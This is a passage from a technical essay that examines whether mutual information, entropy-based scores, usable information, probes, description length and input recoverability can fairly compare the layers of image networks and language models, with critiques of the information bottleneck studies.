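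Ma and colleagues' proof that high concentration means high efficiency needs a stronger assumption. The share of the remaining uncertainty that concerns the label must be constant within each region, and much larger for the bird (γ_fg) than for the background (γ_bg). They assume a larger share for the bird on the grounds that networks usually discard less of the foreground than of the background. This reasoning is close to circular, because concentration is meant to measure whether a particular network does so. If a classifier recognises gulls by the sea behind them, γ_bg may be larger than γ_fg, and the formula then links higher concentration to lower efficiency.

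Treating the shares as constants is a problem even when only the bird matters. A good layer might keep everything that identifies the species and discard the exact position of each feather. It loses no label information, so both shares must be zero. The factor multiplying concentration, C₂ = γ_fg − γ_bg, is then also zero. Concentration drops out of the formula, so the proof doesn't apply to the best layers, which keep all the label information.

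### Does the equitability proof carry over?

Guan and colleagues argue for fairness on theoretical grounds that don't depend on any of these details. They derive their measure from mutual information, which is equitable. This argument works only if the approximation is also equitable.

Kinney and Atwal illustrate equitability with the noisy curve y = x² + ½ + η, where η is random noise. If x runs from 0 to 1, y rises with x and the squared correlation is substantial. If x runs from −1 to 1, y falls and then rises, and the squared correlation is close to zero. The noise is the same in both cases, and the mutual information is 0.72 bits in each.

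If y depends on x only through f(x), then D(f(x); y) = D(x; y) for any measure of dependence D that satisfies the data processing inequality. Since f(x) is computed from x, it can't be more informative about y than x is, so D(f(x); y) ≤ D(x; y). Since x affects y only through f(x), x can't be more informative about y than f(x) is, so D(x; y) ≤ D(f(x); y). An invertible transformation can't change such a measure for the same reason, since its input can be recovered from its output.

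The two-pixel layers show that neither entropy-based measure meets this condition, so neither is equitable in the sense of the proof. The feature (3x₁, x₂) is an invertible function of (x₁, x₂), yet both measures assign it 0.74 bits more discarded information than (x₁, x₂). Averaging over many photographs doesn't remove the gap, because it is the same for every photograph.

The property disappears when Guan and colleagues replace the entropy of all inputs that could have produced a hidden state with the entropy of fitted noise. The approximation error is not small, because the mutual information is usually infinite for a network with continuous inputs and no internal randomness. The size of the finite scores therefore comes from the allowance. Tuning can matter even for direct estimates of mutual information. Kinney and Atwal found that an estimate that looked far from equitable in their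 opponents' simulations became nearly equitable with 5,000 data points and a smoothing parameter of 1 instead of 6.

A measure might still be equitable to a degree. Reshef, Reshef and colleagues (2020) define this weaker idea precisely in *Equitability, Interval Estimation, and Statistical Power*. Their definition applies to a chosen set of relationships and a property of interest, such as the strength of each relationship. For each value of the score, there is a range of strengths that could have produced it. The narrower the widest of these ranges, the more equitable the score is on that set.

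Reshef and colleagues also argue that Kinney and Atwal's best-known negative result, that no useful measure can be perfectly equitable with respect to squared correlation, is limited in scope. The result allows such unusual noise that the exact curve y = x² counts as a noisy version of the line y = x, and it doesn't address approximate equitability. Their argument doesn't affect the positive result that Guan and colleagues rely on, which Reshef and colleagues treat as one version of equitability among several.

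Their definition can show how inequitable CID is. Here the set is all linear layers, and the property is the share of input dimensions that a layer loses. A layer that copies the photograph and a layer that keeps only the sum of its pixels both get the lowest possible CID. A layer with that score may therefore have lost anything from none to almost all of its input dimensions, so CID is about as inequitable as a score can be for this property.

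The result might be much better on a narrower set, such as the trained convolutional layers of VGG networks, where extreme cases like the sum of all pixels are unlikely to occur. Neither Guan and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues measured this. Doing so would require layers whose true loss is known, such as trained layers followed by bottlenecks of several widths. One would then check how closely the scores track the widths across architectures.

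## Can mutual information rank the layers of a network?

Guan and colleagues started from mutual information but lost its guarantees when they replaced it with fitted noise. An obvious remedy is to measure the mutual information itself. It is measured in bits, which mean the same thing at every layer. Invertible maps, such as rescaling and rotation, don't change it, and it can't rise from one layer to the next. In principle, we could score AlexNet's third layer and VGG-16's ninth, and the layer with the higher score would hold more information about the photograph.

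*Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) describes each layer T by its mutual information with the input, I(X;T), and with the correct label, I(T;Y), and plots the pair as a point on the "information plane". Layers that differ only by an invertible map share a point, even if their networks have quite different designs. This invariance seems useful for comparing architectures, but it also gives almost every layer the same I(X;T).

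### Why the scores come out equal

Suppose a network never gives two different inputs the same feature. Then the feature identifies the input, H(X|T) is zero, and I(X;T) equals H(X). This value depends only on the inputs, so it is the same for every layer of every such network. Researchers usually treat the N pictures in a test set as equally likely, which makes H(X) equal to log₂ N. With 10,000 pictures, every layer would score 13.3 bits. Even the class probabilities at the end of the network would score 13.3 bits, as long as no two pictures produced exactly the same probabilities.

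Measuring mutual information with only the sky doesn't help rank the layers. A feature that identifies the photograph also identifies the sky in it, so this mutual information is also at its maximum in every layer.

If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information is typically infinite. It equals H(T) − H(T|X), and the input fully determines the feature, so H(T|X) is the entropy of a quantity with no remaining uncertainty. By the Gaussian formula from the first section, this entropy is −∞, because log σ falls to −∞ as σ shrinks to zero. Subtracting −∞ from a finite H(T) gives +∞. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, cites a proof that covers many common activation functions, including tanh, sigmoid and leaky ReLU. The result also applies to narrow layers because, as Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Estimating Information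 Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, a network can store details of the input in arbitrarily fine variations of a few activations.

Ordinary ReLU units can permanently lose information because they output zero for every negative input. If every unit in a layer outputs zero for two different photographs, the layer's output can't be used to distinguish them. But this rarely happens in a wide layer, because at least one unit almost always differs between the two. In the studies that Geiger reviewed, convolutional layers seemed to behave like invertible functions on the dataset throughout training.

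Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledge that the invariance comes at "a high cost". Shuffling the inputs among themselves leaves the mutual information unchanged, so this measure can't distinguish a simple rule from an almost random one. They suggest adding a little noise to make them distinguishable.

### What binned estimates measure

In their experiments, the values nevertheless changed during training. They trained small tanh networks on 4,096 equally likely 12-digit binary inputs and sorted every activation into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. They then calculated the mutual information between the input and the bin numbers. This mutual information rose early in training and fell slowly for most of the rest. They called the fall compression and believed it largely explains why deep networks don't overfit.

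The true mutual information between the input and each layer could hardly have changed during training, because a tanh network with ordinary weights keeps the 4,096 inputs distinct. Each layer therefore carries log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits about the input throughout. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the measurement with smaller and smaller bins, the curves for all layers converged to this constant.

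Bins can create a difference between layers. For example, four equally likely inputs might give a unit the activations 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, which the next layer multiplies by 10.

| | Bins of width 0.5 | Bins of width 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| First layer: 0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Next layer: 0, 1, 8, 9 | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Each layer has a different activation for each input, so both carry 2 bits. The wide bins merge the first layer's activations into two pairs but separate all of the next layer's, so information seems to rise with depth. Setting the bin width relative to each layer's range would fix this case, but not others. Suppose the next layer squares the activations, giving 0, 0.01, 0.64 and 0.81. Squaring loses no information here because the activations are never negative. Yet with bins one twentieth of each layer's range, the measured information falls from 2 bits in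 the first layer to 1.5 in the next, because 0 and 0.01 share a bin.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, traced the compression phase to this effect. As the weights of a tanh network grow, more activations end up close to −1 or 1. In the extreme case, they all fall into the two outermost bins, leaving about 1 bit per unit. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, which has no upper limit, the ReLU layers showed no compression. Compression also disappeared from most layers of the tanh network when the researchers used narrower bins near −1 and 1. With bins as fine as the computer's numerical precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits.

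Adding noise to the activations instead of binning them has the same weakness. Saxe and colleagues illustrate it with a linear network that has a single hidden unit, h = wx. If x is a standard Gaussian and the analyst adds noise with standard deviation σ to h, the mutual information is

I = ½ log₂(1 + w²/σ²)

(Their printed formula omits the ½.) Without the ReLU, the two networks used earlier to test gradients, with weights 2 and 3 or 0.5 and 12, both compute y = 6x. With σ = 1, the hidden unit has 1.16 bits in the first network and 0.16 bits in the second. The output has 2.60 bits in both, so the information appears to grow with depth. This doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because the noise the analyst adds to the hidden unit never reaches the output. But it means we can't use the inequality to check such estimates. Saxe and colleagues conclude that architectures can no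 longer be compared in a "common currency".

In *Information Bottleneck*, Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) recount that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on the conference's public review forum, where they accused their critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two other estimators and still found no compression in ReLU networks. Later studies didn't settle the matter. Of the 20 entries in Geiger's overview of the literature, six found compression, five did not and nine had mixed results. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reformulated the theory and reported clear compression phases in settings where the standard version fails.

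Goldfeld and colleagues argue convincingly that binned mutual information measures how tightly features cluster, relative to the width of the bins. During training, the features of inputs from the same class often move closer together, so more of them fall into the same bin and the estimate drops although no information has been lost. Geiger reaches a similar conclusion and adds that the width of added noise plays the same role as the width of the bins. Clustering may well be worth knowing about, but widening the bins has the same effect as shrinking the features, so the estimate depends on the layer's scale, just as a raw gradient does.

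Comparisons between layers are even less reliable when they measure single neurons. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, reduced each neuron's activation to one bit and calculated its mutual information with the class label. On two collections of small images, the values generally rose towards deeper layers. The information that a whole layer carries about the label can't rise in this way, so the increase is in what each neuron carries by itself, much of which other neurons in its layer may duplicate.

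This difference matters when choosing which neurons to remove. When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the neurons of a ReLU network together and removed those with the least information, accuracy fell more than when they removed neurons at random. Within a single layer, though, neurons with more information tended to matter more. They conclude that it is "ill-advised" to compare these quantities across layers.

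### Language models keep the whole prompt

For language models, the claim that every layer holds the same information has a proof. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, consider decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots. They prove that, with probability one, two different prompts never produce the same hidden state at the last token. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) The theorem has several conditions:

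- The vocabulary and the maximum length of a prompt are finite.
- Each block has at least one attention head, and all components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. GELU and tanh qualify, but ReLU doesn't, because of its kink at zero.
- The initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, on the full dataset or on batches.

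The proof treats the squared distance between the hidden states of two prompts as a function of the model's weights. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, which a random draw has zero probability of hitting. The distance isn't zero everywhere because some weights separate the two prompts, for example by making an attention head copy the first token that differs into the last position. So the prompts almost surely have different states before training. A gradient step can't map a region with volume onto a set without volume, so the states almost surely remain different after training.

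One can still build exceptions by hand, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings, so that swapping one for the other changes nothing. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers and plain gradient descent. Tests on real models therefore matter, because computers round numbers and developers usually train large models with more complex optimisers.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts through six language models and compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token states. They counted two states as a collision if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and found none. They then took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, added every possible next token to each and compared the results. They again found no collisions, and the paper reports over 343 billion pairs per model. That number fits Gemma 3-1B, whose vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens. But it is too high for GPT-2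 Small, the other model in this test, whose 50,257 tokens allow at most 126 billion pairs. Rounding the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits caused no collisions either.

The full set of hidden states at any layer determines the last state of the final layer, so it must also differ between prompts. Every layer of such a model therefore has the same mutual information with the prompt. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between the last-token states of two prompts rose from 0.001 in the first layer to 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. Noise or bins of a fixed size, such as 0.05, could make the closest prompts indistinguishable in the first layer but not in the last. The estimated mutual information could then rise with depth while the true value stayed constant.

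Nikolaou and colleagues also turned the theorem into an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the hidden states at one layer. SIPIT works from left to right, because the state at each position in a decoder-only model depends only on the tokens up to that point. Once it knows the earlier tokens, it tries candidates for the next one until the model reproduces the observed state. At worst it tries the whole vocabulary at every position, but using gradients, it usually finds the right token much sooner. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, in 28 seconds on average, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried candidates in random order. In versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, it tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary on average.

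SIPIT needs the states at all positions. The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered text from GPT-2's last layer with a different search. Their method adjusts an artificial word vector until the model's output matches the observed state, then looks for the nearest real tokens. It exactly recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts from web pages when it checked up to 2,000 candidates per position. With 10,000 candidates and twice as many search steps, it recovered 97.5%. Most failures involved common function words, whose vectors lie close to many others. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered everything and was 27 to 47 times faster. The hidden states held the same information in all these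 tests, but the amount recovered depended on the method and the effort, which mutual information by definition does not measure.

### Making noise part of the network

If noise added by an analyst is arbitrary, one could instead study networks that run with noise. Goldfeld and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during both training and use. The noise at each layer passes to the next, so the data processing inequality holds again, and the mutual information is finite. Small amounts of noise did little harm. In a network for recognising handwritten digits, validation errors rose from about 50 without noise to 51 at a noise level of 0.1 and 2,200 at 0.5.

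This approach requires many samples. In one experiment with a small network, the theory required 4 billion samples to guarantee an error below about 0.8 nats (1.2 bits). In practice, 4 million were enough, but in general the number needed grows exponentially with the width of the layer. Noise of a fixed size also brings back the rescaling problem, because two networks that would compute the same function without noise can differ in how well their hidden layers resist it. This is a real difference between the networks when they run with noise, but it doesn't show which one would hold more information if both ran without it.

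Dropout is a more natural source of noise, because many networks already use it in training. The usual version switches off units at random, while Gaussian dropout multiplies each activation by a random factor that averages 1. In *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) prove that Gaussian dropout makes the mutual information finite in networks with real-analytic activation functions. An earlier proof covered ReLU.

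Multiplicative noise also solves the rescaling problem. If we divide a unit's activations by 4, the noise shrinks by the same factor, so the noisy activations can be scaled back and carry the same information. This works even if every unit has its own factor. But the noise still determines how far apart activations must be to remain distinguishable, and that distance grows with their size. With 10% noise, activations between 100 and 101 would be almost indistinguishable, while activations between 0 and 1 would stay fairly distinct, even though the next layer's bias could easily subtract the extra 100. The result also depends on the strength of the dropout, which developers choose to improve training. They normally switch dropout off when the network is in use, and without it the mutual information is infinite again.

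Finite values don't necessarily show how a layer arranges its inputs either. Adilova and colleagues measured about 500 trained models with eight architectures, some with Gaussian dropout and others with noise that the network learns to adjust. Low mutual information did not reliably go with tight clusters of inputs from the same class, and the relationship could reverse with the training settings. In their simplest example, two layers can have the same score for different reasons because strong noise and tight clusters both lower the mutual information, but only tight clusters show up in a measure of geometry.

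### Networks with a limited number of states

Lorenzen and colleagues calculated mutual information exactly instead of estimating it. They trained networks with 8-bit activations, which can take only 256 values each. Because rounding to these values is part of the network, they could count its states directly. On the task with 4,096 inputs, they saw compression in the last hidden layer of tanh networks but in none of the hidden layers of ReLU networks. This largely supports Saxe and colleagues, but it also shows that the original tanh result was not purely an artefact of binning.

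Exact measurement doesn't solve the ranking problem, because 8 bits per unit are usually more than enough to keep all inputs distinct. For handwritten digits, Lorenzen and colleagues got informative values only by narrowing the network to two units, which limited its accuracy to about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but nearly all their layers had the maximum score. The excess capacity would be far greater in AlexNet and VGG-16, where a layer of 4,096 units with 8 bits each has 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible states but needs only 10,000 to keep a test set of 10,000 photographs distinct.

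Binary networks, whose units output only 0 or 1, have the fewest states per unit. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 of them on four datasets. The mutual information of a layer can't exceed its number of units, so it is always finite, but estimating it still requires a large enough test set. They calculate that about 800 test inputs suffice for a layer of seven units and 10,000 for ten. By the same formula, 20 units would need nearly 3 billion. When a layer is too wide for the test set, almost every input produces its own pattern of zeros and ones, and the estimate settles at log₂ N, where N is the number of test inputs, regardless of what the network has learned.

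Within these limits, mutual information can reveal differences between layers. In one network trained on handwritten digits, a layer's information about the input ended only slightly above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which suggests that the layer had reduced the images to little more than one pattern per digit. In another network, the third layer's information rose towards that of the second, a sign that the third layer was discarding very little. Most of the networks compressed their inputs late in training, but Nothnagel and Geiger found no consistent link between compression and accuracy on new data, so a layer with less information about the input is not necessarily better.

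### Using the regions of a ReLU network

ReLU networks provide discrete states without rounding. For any input, each unit is either on (positive) or off (zero), and all inputs with the same pattern form a region in which the network is a linear function. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) uses this pattern, Π, as a discrete label for the input. The mutual information between the label Π and the correct class Y is called the routing information, and it is one term in an exact decomposition:

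I(Y;T) = I(Y;Π) + I(Y;T|Π) − I(Y;Π|T)

The second term is the information the feature adds about the class within a region. The third is the information lost when we see only the feature and not which region the input came from.

Measuring the routing information doesn't require choosing a bin width. Rescaling doesn't affect it either, because dividing a unit's weights and bias by a positive number can't switch the unit on or off. In 75 small networks, its estimates had correlations of 0.89 to 0.92 with those of three established estimators. However, it applies only to piecewise linear networks, such as ReLU networks, so it can't be used to compare them with a GELU transformer.

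Routing information is also unsuitable for ranking the layers of one network. The pattern at a given layer includes the on-off states of all earlier layers, so each new layer can only divide the regions further. Routing information rose with depth on all three datasets in the study, but it could not have fallen, even if a layer had discarded most of its input.

The more serious limit is again the number of samples. When there are almost as many regions as test inputs, nearly every input has a region to itself, and the estimate reaches its maximum, the entropy of the class labels. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* shows this with a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. The network classified only 15.9% of the test inputs correctly, about what guessing would give with seven classes, but its routing information was 2.43 bits out of a possible 2.64.

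Merging regions in which the network computes nearly the same linear function partly solves this problem, but it requires choosing a tolerance, whereas the original method had no settings to choose. With handwritten digits reduced to 10 or more numbers per image and a tolerance of 0.5, merging brought the estimate to between 0.27 and 0.43 bits below the ceiling in networks 15 units wide. In networks 50 units wide, it changed the estimate by at most 0.004 bits. In convolutional networks and networks with skip connections, nearly every data point has its own region, so the routing information of AlexNet and VGG-16 would probably be at the ceiling as well.

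## Does it help to measure only what a limited decoder can recover?

Mutual information is the same for almost every layer because it assumes an unlimited decoder. Limiting the decoder gives layers different scores, and a suitable decoder can also cancel any rescaling. But each score then depends on the decoder as well as the layer, as it already did with reconstruction uncertainty, so a comparison is fair only if the decoder suits both layers equally well.

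### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define usable information as the drop in prediction loss when a limited decoder receives the feature. We first choose a family V of decoders, such as all linear classifiers, and something to predict, Y. H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that any decoder in the family achieves without the feature S, and H_V(Y|S) is the lowest it achieves with it. The loss is −log₂ of the probability that the decoder gave to the correct answer. The usable information is

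I_V(S → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|S)

V-usable information equals the mutual information if the decoder family contains every possible decoder. For smaller families, it can't be negative as long as the decoders are free to ignore the feature. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) points out that estimating it requires training only two models, one with the input and one without.

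Unlike mutual information, usable information can rise from one layer to the next. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are each black (0) or white (1), with all four combinations equally likely, and Y is whether they differ. A linear classifier on the two pixels can do no better than answer "50%" every time, so the usable information about Y is 0 bits. If the next layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), one of these equals 1 whenever the pixels differ, and both are 0 otherwise. A linear classifier can add them and answer with near certainty, so the usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information is 1 bit at both layers.

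The information a limited decoder can recover can increase with depth without violating the data processing inequality, which limits only the total information. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, a computed feature creates no new information but can make existing information more usable. We can therefore no longer use the inequality to catch a faulty measure, since a score that rises with depth may be correct.

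Xu and colleagues show that when a linear decoder predicts a continuous target using bell curves of fixed width, the usable information is the target's total variance times R², the share of that variance the decoder recovers. We can apply this measure to the four two-pixel layers used earlier to test CID, with the two pixels as the target.

| Layer | R², unrelated pixels | R², pixels with correlation 0.9 |
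|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| (3x₁, x₂) | 1 | 1 |

R² avoids both of CID's errors. The layer (3x₁, x₂) ties with the perfect copy because the decoder can divide by 3, and the two layers that lose a dimension score lower. The decoder can likewise undo any invertible linear map of the feature, so rotations and unit-by-unit rescaling don't change R² in any architecture.

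The measure is independent of a layer's scale only if the decoder's weights can be of any size. Decoders for very wide layers usually need a penalty on large weights to avoid overfitting, and the penalty makes the scale matter again. Xu and colleagues prove that estimates from limited data are reliable, but their result for linear regression assumes a cap on the size of the weights, so it doesn't cover decoders with unrestricted weights.

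### How strong should a probe be?

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from a layer's feature while the network stays frozen. They have long disagreed about how powerful probes should be.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, warn that a powerful probe may learn the task itself, whatever the layer represents. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers above its word vectors, for parts of speech. As a control, they gave every word a random tag that it kept in all sentences, so that a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%,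 a selectivity of 4.5 points.

Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's layers. With a linear probe, the first layer had slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). A layer can also gain selectivity by making the word's identity harder to decode, so this result doesn't show that the second layer contains more information about parts of speech.

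Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for using the strongest probe available. A probe's average loss can't fall below the true conditional entropy, so the best probe gives the closest estimate of the mutual information. They see no difference between a probe learning the task and a layer encoding it. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, reply that the distinction is valid, but find that the two sides' methods for choosing a probe are nearly equivalent.

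Pimentel and colleagues' argument undermines itself when applied to ranking layers. They point out that BERT's features contain exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence, so a perfect probe would give every layer the same score. This is the problem limited decoders are supposed to solve. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge the gap and call for a formal definition of "ease of extraction".

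### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020) offer one such definition in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They calculate how many bits a sender needs to send all the labels to a receiver who already has the features. In the "online" version, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any model. Both sides then train the same probe on these labels, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next portion. Encoding a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave that label. The sender and receiver repeat this with larger and larger portions. If the property is easy to read from the features, the probe learns it early and the total code is short.

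Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with the larger probe, this time with two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kbit | 302 kbit |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kbit | 515 kbit |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kbit | 717 kbit |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 75% more bits to transmit. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed could reverse the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2, but their code lengths remained clearly different.

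Voita and Titov also tried a "variational" code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. They report that it agrees with the online code, which is true of the broad trends but not of every ranking. For recognising named entities, the variational code ranks layer 1 above layer 2 (27 kbit against 30), while the online code ranks layer 2 first (26 against 27). For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code even ranks a second layer with random weights above the trained one (54.3 kbit against 56.8), while the online code clearly ranks the trained one higher.

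ELMo's layers all have 1,024 units, so these experiments don't show whether code lengths are comparable between layers of different widths. The method also requires categorical targets, as *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) notes, so it can't directly measure how well a decoder rebuilds continuous values.

### Reading the layers of language models

Researchers still use these controls on larger models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts Hewitt and Liang's test to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It checks that probes don't succeed merely by detecting a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning.

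Researchers have also compared layers within one model by their usable information. In *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how well each layer predicts an answer that appears in the text supplied with a question. In Llama models, intermediate layers generally scored higher than the last one. Taking Llama 2 7B's answers from its best intermediate layer instead of the last raised its score on one dataset from 54.32 to 70.76.

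Their decoder was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output head to an intermediate layer. The definition of usable information requires the best decoder in a family, but the logit lens is a single fixed decoder. If a layer stores the answer in a direction that the output head doesn't read, the score is low even if a linear probe could easily find the answer.

The logit lens is easy to apply across architectures because every model has an output head, but its scores depend on how closely a layer's coordinates match those of the last layer. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) compares it with another decoder, the "representation lens", on two models with 32 billion parameters. The representation lens recovered the model's final token from early layers, while the logit lens mostly failed until the last phase. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition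 Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) leaves two models out of its comparison of layers because the logit lens gave no meaningful predictions for them.

A trained decoder can still recover far less than a feature contains. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders to rebuild a whole text from the last layer's state at the last token. For a Llama 3 model with about a billion parameters, the decoder recovered 34.8% of the tokens in 16-token texts but only 5.3% in 512-token texts. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that this state almost surely identifies the entire prompt, so the decoder missed the other tokens because they are hard to decode.

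Badger also ran a test with a known answer. He trained networks to compress and rebuild texts, then froze the compressing half and trained a new decoder for it. In one design, the original decoder recovered 91.84% of the tokens and the new one 76.96%. In a transformer, the figures were 43.3% and 33.5%. Badger considers the underestimate minor, but a gap of 10 to 15 points could easily reverse the ranking of two similar models.

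### Recovering a layer's own input

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) studies nine image networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet and VGG-16. It measures how much of each convolutional layer's own input a decoder can rebuild from the layer's output.

A convolutional layer computes its output at each position from a small patch of its input. In VGG-16's ninth layer, a patch covers 3 × 3 positions in 512 channels, or 4,608 numbers, and the layer turns it into 512 numbers. Spiridonov and colleagues took one patch from each of 40,000 images and fitted a linear decoder to rebuild the patches from the outputs. Recoverability is the decoder's R² on patches from 8,000 other images. Because the decoder handles one patch at a time, its size doesn't depend on the size of the feature map.

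Recoverability generally fell with depth. Among layers with patches larger than 1 × 1, it dropped in seven of the nine networks from about 1 in the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the final step.

Effective compression predicted recoverability more consistently. It is the number of directions that contain 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, divided by the number of output channels. Its rank correlation with recoverability ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 across networks, excluding AlexNet, which had too few layers. Depth correlated more strongly in VGG-16 (−0.97) and GoogLeNet, but only weakly in ResNet50 (−0.28) and MobileNetV2 (−0.18), where wide and narrow layers alternate. Four layers of ResNet50 have identical shapes, but one has an effective compression of 3.5, about half that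 of the others. Its recoverability is 0.85, compared with 0.38 to 0.52 for the other three.

Much of this correlation follows from the mathematics. A linear decoder that receives 512 numbers can vary its output in at most 512 directions, so its R² can't exceed the share of the input's variance in the 512 strongest directions. If those directions hold 98% of the variance, the limit is at least 0.98; otherwise it is lower. The result is still useful because it shows how strongly a layer's score depends on its width and the variety of its input before its trained weights have any effect.

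### Separating training from architecture

To find out what the trained weights contribute, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced one layer's weights with random ones and measured recoverability on the same patches. The random layer has the same shape and activation function, so the difference between the two scores reflects the weights.

In 10 of the 13 networks tested, trained layers on average kept slightly less of their input than random ones. The average difference ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. Some types of layer showed larger differences, in both directions. In SqueezeNet, training raised recoverability by 0.167 in layers that reduce the number of channels and lowered it by 0.130 in layers with larger patches.

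The control isolates only the effect of training one layer's weights, because the random layer still receives input from trained layers. In the last layer of VGG-16, recoverability was 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10 but 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. Averaged over all layers, the difference between these two versions of the network was almost the same with random weights (0.123) as with trained weights (0.124). The task therefore changed the layers' inputs more than it changed how the layers processed them.

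Trained and random weights differ in many ways at once, so Spiridonov and colleagues also copied single properties of the trained weights into the random layer:

- Copying the directions in which the layer reads and writes (the singular vectors of its weight matrix) raised recoverability in 11 of 13 networks.
- Copying how strongly it responds in each direction (the singular values) lowered it in all 13.
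- Matching how often each unit is active also lowered it in all 13.
- Copying the scale and shift of the normalisation lowered it in 9 of the 10 networks that have them.

These effects can cancel. In ResNet50, the directions added 0.035, while the strengths and the activity levels subtracted 0.021 and 0.022, and the overall difference between trained and random weights was −0.003. Training can therefore change a layer even when the overall difference is near zero. No single property accounted for the difference in every network.

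### Is the same decoder the same test?

Spiridonov and colleagues checked their choice of decoder by adding a hidden layer up to 16 times as wide as the feature. They tested four layers in each of five networks, and the difference between trained and random weights kept its sign in 18 of the 20 cases. But the difference typically changed by 0.010, and four of the nine ImageNet networks have average differences smaller than that, so the sign of those averages means little.

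Comparisons between different layers are less reliable. The criterion set before the study was that extra width should make almost no difference in at least 80% of cases, but only 63% passed. All the layers without a bottleneck passed, but only 44% of those with one did. A linear decoder therefore underestimates narrow layers more than wide ones, which exaggerates the differences between them. The comparison with a random layer of the same shape is less affected, because the decoder underestimates both.

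Working with patches introduces another bias. Suppose a 3 × 3 layer copies the central value of every channel. Its complete output equals its input, so it has lost nothing. But the decoder receives only one output position and has to reconstruct nine input positions. If neighbouring values are unrelated, R² is 1/9, whereas a 1 × 1 layer that does the same copying scores 1. Low recoverability in a 3 × 3 layer may therefore mean only that the rest of the patch is available from neighbouring output positions.

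R² also depends on the relative scale of the target's channels. Rescaling them all equally doesn't change it, but channels with more variance count for more. Suppose a patch has two unrelated channels of equal variance and the layer keeps only the first, so R² is 0.5. If we halve the second channel in the previous layer and double any weights applied to it, the network's output stays the same but R² rises to 0.8. Using the photograph's pixels as the target would avoid this, because their scale is fixed.

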